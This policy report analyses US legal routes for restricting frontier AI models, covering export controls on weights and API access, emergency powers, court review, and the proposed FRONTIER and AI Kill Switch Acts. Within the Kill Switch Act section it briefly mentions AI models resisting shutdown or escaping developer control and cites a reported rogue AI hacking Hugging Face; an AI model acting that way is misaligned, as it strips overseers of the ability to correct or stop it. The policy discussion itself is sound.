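Supporters can make a case for controls even if they work only temporarily. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A delay of a few months could give software companies enough time to fix flaws that a new model has found. The delay would also matter more if AI progress sped up, because a seven-month lead would then mean a larger difference in ability.

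Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of chip restrictions backfired by pushing China to build cheaper, more self-sufficient AI and give it away. They point out that in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. By mid-2026, they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models there.

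They also describe how competitors took advantage of the Fable shutdown. The day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised "borderless" access. Japan's Sakana AI promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think already build on Alibaba's Qwen.

This evidence shows that customers have alternatives, but not that controls caused them to switch. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can change models easily and often care about price, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Most of the growth in Chinese models' share must have come before June. Z.ai must have started work on GLM-5.2 before the shutdown, so the shutdown helped it market the model but wasn't its reason for building it. Chinese laboratories also had strong commercial reasons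 to improve their models whether or not they could buy American chips.

The argument is stronger against controls on API access than against controls on chips. A foreign company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has few good substitutes, because Chinese chips are weaker and in short supply. A company that loses access to an American model can often switch to an open-weight one within days, especially if it has planned for the loss. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing has even discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, to create demand for Chinese chips. That suggests chip controls may eventually produce competitors to American chips, but building a chip industry takes years.

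Controls on weights alone would drive away the fewest customers. Most would be foreign governments and companies that want to run an American model on their own servers, for privacy or so that nobody can switch it off. These buyers have the most reason to choose an open-weight model instead.

### Rules in China, the European Union and Britain

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and later open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's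 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until China adopts a final list.

The draft resembles the Diffusion Rule more than the Fable directive, because it would restrict private transfers of models but not ordinary online use. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But even with simplified licensing, Beijing could delay or refuse the release of a powerful open-weight model. If it did, American controls might gain more time than they do now.

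The European Union and Britain have not followed the United States in specifically listing model weights for export control. The EU added quantum computers and more semiconductor technology to its dual-use export list in 2025, and Britain made similar additions in 2024. A model designed for weapons could still need a licence under their general military controls.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give both the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the EU's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026. No US federal rule imposes a similar duty on every frontier developer. The US control list has had no specific entry for model weights since November, when BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule's entry.

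## What would make executive action last

As of late November 2026, the United States had no published rule on who could receive a frontier model's weights or use such a model from abroad. BIS had written a rule on weights and deleted it, and Commerce had restricted access to two models by letter and withdrawn the letter after 18 days. A durable measure would have to survive a new president, a court challenge and a change in technology. Existing statutes offer several ways to write one, but none holds up well against all three.

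### What existing law offers

#### A published export control

BIS could put model weights back on the Commerce Control List. Sending weights abroad is an export, so this would be the easiest measure to defend under the 2018 export control law, ECRA. It would not restrict foreign customers who use a model through an API.

Once agencies identify an emerging technology under ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817), the State Department must propose a matching control to the international bodies that coordinate export rules. If a body has not adopted the control within three years, the agency in charge may decide whether to keep a U.S.-only control. The main body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so a proposal on weights would probably fail there.

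BIS can also act faster by using 0Y521, a temporary category in its regulations for items that no existing entry covers but that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. If the Defense and State departments agree, BIS can add an item with immediate effect. The classification lasts a year, and BIS can normally renew it twice if the government has proposed an international control. In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and required a licence for every country except Canada. It could do the same for model weights, and every developer would then face the same published rule.

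A new president could easily repeal such a rule. Agencies normally have to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. ECRA exempts export controls from these duties, so BIS could remove the rule almost immediately. *Administrative procedure* (2024), the U.S. Code section on export controls, would only require the president to notify two congressional committees in advance and explain the change. Officials could also leave the rule in place and stop enforcing it, as they did in May 2025.

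#### Emergency powers

IEEPA, the sanctions law, covers more than export controls do and works faster. Once a president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreigner has an interest. That could include a foreign customer's contract for API access, and the government would not have to prove that access is an export. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year, and a successor can end it by signing a proclamation.

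The main obstacle is IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok under IEEPA in 2020, but two federal judges blocked him, largely because people used the app to share information. Treasury interprets the exemption as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. Under that interpretation, the exemption fits finished weights better than it fits answers, which a model writes on request.

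Congress also copied the exemption into ECRA, where section 4817 bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology power on anything that IEEPA exempts. Lutnick cited section 4817 in the Fable directive, so the exemption limits that part of his legal basis too, although the Harvard Law Review described the export regulations as lacking this limit. The government could reply that the exemption doesn't cover exports controlled for national security under an older law, but Congress largely repealed that law in 2018.

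Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, also rests on IEEPA. It lets Commerce block American purchases and use of communications technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 Commerce used it to ban sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. Commerce could use the order against a Chinese company's chatbot in the United States, but it would do little to keep an American model's weights from leaving the country.

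#### Reports and contracts

The Defense Production Act is useful mainly for finding out what developers have. The Biden administration began collecting reports about three months after Biden's order, and WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the president can still demand such information. But reporting does not prevent exports or theft. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, and a president can end a reporting programme by revoking one order.

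Contract conditions are harder to challenge in court because the company has agreed to them, and they can outlast a president if officials write them into long contracts. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that standards from Order 14409's voluntary programme may later become procurement requirements.

The president's general power over contracts has limits. Courts blocked Biden's Covid-19 vaccine requirement for federal contractors' employees because they doubted that a law on efficient purchasing allowed it. The Pentagon's new security framework for AI is less open to that challenge because Congress ordered it in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act.

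| Legal basis | What it could restrict | How fast it works | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control list entry under ECRA | Exports of weights; access only if access counts as an export | Months, or longer with public comment | BIS deletes it or stops enforcing it |
| Temporary category 0Y521 | The same | Days to weeks once agencies agree | It expires after a year unless BIS renews it |
| IEEPA | Dealings with foreign customers, except in informational materials | Same day | The president ends the emergency or lets it lapse; a court applies the exemption |
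| Order 13873 | Foreign adversaries' technology in the United States | Months to years | The president revokes the order or ends the emergency |
| Defense Production Act | Nothing directly; it makes companies report | About three months in 2023–24 | The president revokes the order; Congress lets the Act lapse |
| Procurement | Suppliers' handling of weights and models | As agencies sign new contracts | Officials change the terms; a company gives up federal work |

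### How a court could strike down a control

#### What judges may still review

Companies usually challenge a federal regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act by arguing that officials ignored evidence or gave poor reasons. ECRA exempts export controls from these challenges. The previous export law had the same exemption, but Congress also stated in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure and judicial review* that it wanted proposed rules and public comment wherever practicable. ECRA's equivalent section omits that statement.

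A developer can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or that officials acted entirely outside their powers. The second argument is very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Section 4817's ban on controlling informational materials might count as one, so it could matter a lot in a case about model access.

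ECRA also guarantees a formal hearing before the government imposes most civil penalties. But a company gets that hearing only after officials accuse it of violating an export control. A developer that violated a control to challenge its legality would risk criminal charges if it lost.

#### Exceeding the statute

If a court does consider what the export law means, it will decide for itself. For 40 years judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Commerce can no longer win just by showing that "export" could reasonably include access through an API. It has more freedom where Congress expressly gave it a choice, as in section 4817, which tells it to set "appropriate" controls. That helps Commerce defend how strict a control is, but it doesn't help it defend a new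 definition of export.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) made it riskier to use old statutes in new ways. Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and six justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs.

Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. They wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt, and they counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose any in about 50 years. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Because no majority relied on the doctrine, it is uncertain how far it applies to export controls.

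The ruling threatens controls on access more than controls on weights. Commerce had not treated the use of an online program as an export before June 2026, and the power to decide which foreigners may use American AI is important. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Legion LegalTech, which sued over the Fable directive, relies on the major questions doctrine.

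A licence requirement for sending weights abroad is a much more ordinary use of export law. The tariff ruling also leaves IEEPA's central powers intact, because Congress expressly listed the power to prohibit exports there but did not mention tariffs.

#### Free speech

Mark and Scher expect courts to find that the First Amendment protects the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights. Researchers publish algorithms to explain ideas, while weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader and mainly direct a computer. The distinction is sensible, but no court has ruled on it. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, so a rule on outputs would face a stronger challenge than a rule on weights.

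They see secrecy rules for AI research as the most vulnerable measure. To stop researchers from publishing, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A licensing system for releasing models would face an easier test if it had enough procedural protections. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required officials to decide within a short, fixed time, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court ruling. Ordinary export licensing gives officials much more freedom than that.

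A control would also be easier to defend if a developer could apply it to foreigners alone. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans do, and they lost access to Fable too.

#### What a statute adds

By passing a clear law, Congress can protect a measure from a court challenge more easily than from a president who doesn't want to enforce it. In 2020, courts blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok by executive order. In 2024, Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. But after returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement.

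### Procedures that would make a restriction easier to defend

#### Remedies short of a shutdown

Rasser, a former technology executive now at the US policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that in June officials had no option between doing nothing and switching off two models worldwide. He proposes that the response depend on what testers find.

| Finding | Proposed response |
|---|---|
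| A narrow jailbreak | The developer fixes it and monitors use |
| Moderate help for people misusing the model | Release with conditions, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and mandatory fixes |
| An acute national security threat | Emergency order and classified review |

In June, Anthropic would have put Amazon's jailbreak in the top row, and officials would have put it in the bottom row. A scale of responses therefore works only if both sides trust whoever does the testing.

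Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency built around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It would have 72 hours to check a claim about an acute threat, and could then issue a temporary order. An independent evaluator would have to confirm the problem, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

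The agency could plausibly test a frontier model in seventy-two hours because it would only have to check one specific claim and would already have results from its standard 30-day review before release. A claim about a model that the agency had never tested would be much harder to check in time.

#### Limits on officials

The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever law officials use, which would prevent them from avoiding these safeguards by switching from export law to sanctions. It also wants the safeguards to cover restrictions on open-weight models.

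It also suggests that Congress could override a restriction. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has not been able to cancel executive action by its vote alone, so an override would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. An automatic expiry date would probably be a stronger check, because officials would have to act and give fresh reasons to keep the restriction.

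Some developers accept that the government should be able to stop a release. Rozenshtein quotes an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published days before the Fable directive. Amodei wrote that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessment shows to be unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

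Published criteria would help developers challenge a decision. Under Order 14409, officials share test results with a developer only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for answering its questions. WSGR Data Advisor notes that developers have little chance of contesting a finding that their model is covered, because the record is classified and the standard is undefined. It also describes any covered model as a strong candidate for export controls. A developer that volunteers a model for review may therefore give officials the evidence they need to restrict it.

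The proposals differ most on who should make the decision and when. Rasser would make pre-release review standard for frontier models. He argues that this review would mostly run alongside developers' existing testing, and that foreign buyers might value official approval. Amodei's proposal depends on outside assessors, while the Center for American Progress would let the president act, with Congress and the courts as checks.

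#### Staff and independence

None of this would work without technical staff. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. He also wants CAISI to pay above normal civil service rates and borrow experts from the NSA and the national laboratories.

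To protect the agency from political pressure, Rasser proposes fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, funding from Congress instead of industry fees, and several competing evaluators. The fixed terms may not offer much protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the president could dismiss the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, even though Congress had tried to prevent this. Written findings and expiry dates are probably safer because they don't depend on who runs the agency.

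#### Agreement with allies

Rasser wants allied governments to start by recognising each other's security tests, so that companies could avoid repeating the same tests in each country. The governments would then agree on common standards and only later coordinate export controls. He would start with CAISI's international network of 10 governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

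An international agreement would make a control harder for a new president to abandon quietly. Allies would have more reason to join if American decisions were predictable, because their hospitals and banks could otherwise lose access without warning. An agreement would not solve the problem of Chinese open-weight models, because China is unlikely to join.

### The case for secrecy, speed and discretion

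Formal procedures take time that officials may not have. Mark and Scher favour government approval of new models but worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. If a rival can match an American model in seven months, six months of public comment would use up most of that lead.

If officials publicly describe a jailbreak in enough detail to justify an order, they may also show attackers how to reproduce it. Some evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages, and the government could lose those sources by revealing what it knows.

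Discretion also lets officials respond to dangers that nobody predicted or that Order 14409's hacking tests do not measure. Informal requests, such as the one that limited the launch of GPT-5.6, can be less disruptive than a formal ban.

These are good reasons to let officials act before a hearing and keep some evidence secret, but much weaker reasons for orders with no expiry date or appeal. Judges can examine classified evidence privately, and officials can publish a decision with sensitive details removed. Informality also draws political criticism. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

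### Bills to restrict frontier models

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it ran to 269 pages and would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. On July 23 the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is based on one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

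#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a general duty to protect model weights, which federal law now lacks. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework that includes cybersecurity for their weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, and an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would also have to report any theft of weights to Commerce.

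The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. For weapons, including cyber weapons, the model would have to give help that is not publicly available. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because other models could find the same flaws.

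An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an urgent case the order can come first.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on a written finding.
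4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

The Secretary could restrict only certain users or uses, and would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. An order would normally cover new models trained largely on the restricted model's answers, although Commerce would struggle to enforce this against a developer in China.

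The bill leaves a large gap in court review because judges could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The Fable controls lasted 18 days, so under the bill the government could have imposed and lifted them without any court deciding whether the Secretary had met the legal test. The public might not have seen the order either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

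Section 8 would also be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order issued under another law. This is the bill's strongest protection against a repeat of what happened in June. But in June Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and a future Secretary could claim that this reason is different from imminent catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the decision.

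The bill could also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so the bill would give it no power to restrict a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It targets state laws on frontier AI safety, such as those in California and New York.

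#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and cut off users. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a model resisting shutdown or escaping its developer's control. Unintended conduct by a model would also count if it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

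| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| When | Before the harm, if the risk is imminent | After an incident |
| How long it lasts | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit |
| Appeal to the department | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours; decision within five days |
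| Appeal to a court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers an earlier route to court, but it would do little about most of the risks that executive action has targeted so far. It does not cover distillation or weight theft by people, and it would probably cover a jailbreak only if the jailbreak had already caused serious harm.

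The bill would cover systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Suppose an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours:

69 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $69 million and the model would no longer be covered. The bill partly solves this problem by requiring Homeland Security to update its definitions every year.

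Brendan Steinhauser of the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI told Computer Weekly that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. But The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The bill limits that discretion somewhat by requiring a specific incident, but it defines loss of control broadly enough to include a model disobeying its developer in a high-stakes setting.

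An older Senate bill, from 2025, would go further than either House bill. It would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for risks such as loss of control and use as weapons by foreign adversaries, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

#### Prospects in the next Congress

None of these bills was close to becoming law in the autumn. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pushed for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena,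 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Congress can also pass AI measures through the defence bill, since it enacts one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version for fiscal 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Separate bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse if they are still pending in early January 2027.

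Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Committees could then use hearings and subpoenas to seek the unpublished review framework and the evidence behind the Fable directive without Trump's agreement.

New legislation will be harder because Trump could veto a bill that limits his freedom to restrict models, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. They might have more success with a bill that also gives the administration something it lacks, such as secure legal authority over model access. Congress could also attach limits to the next defence bill. Presidents are reluctant to veto these bills, though Trump vetoed one in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.
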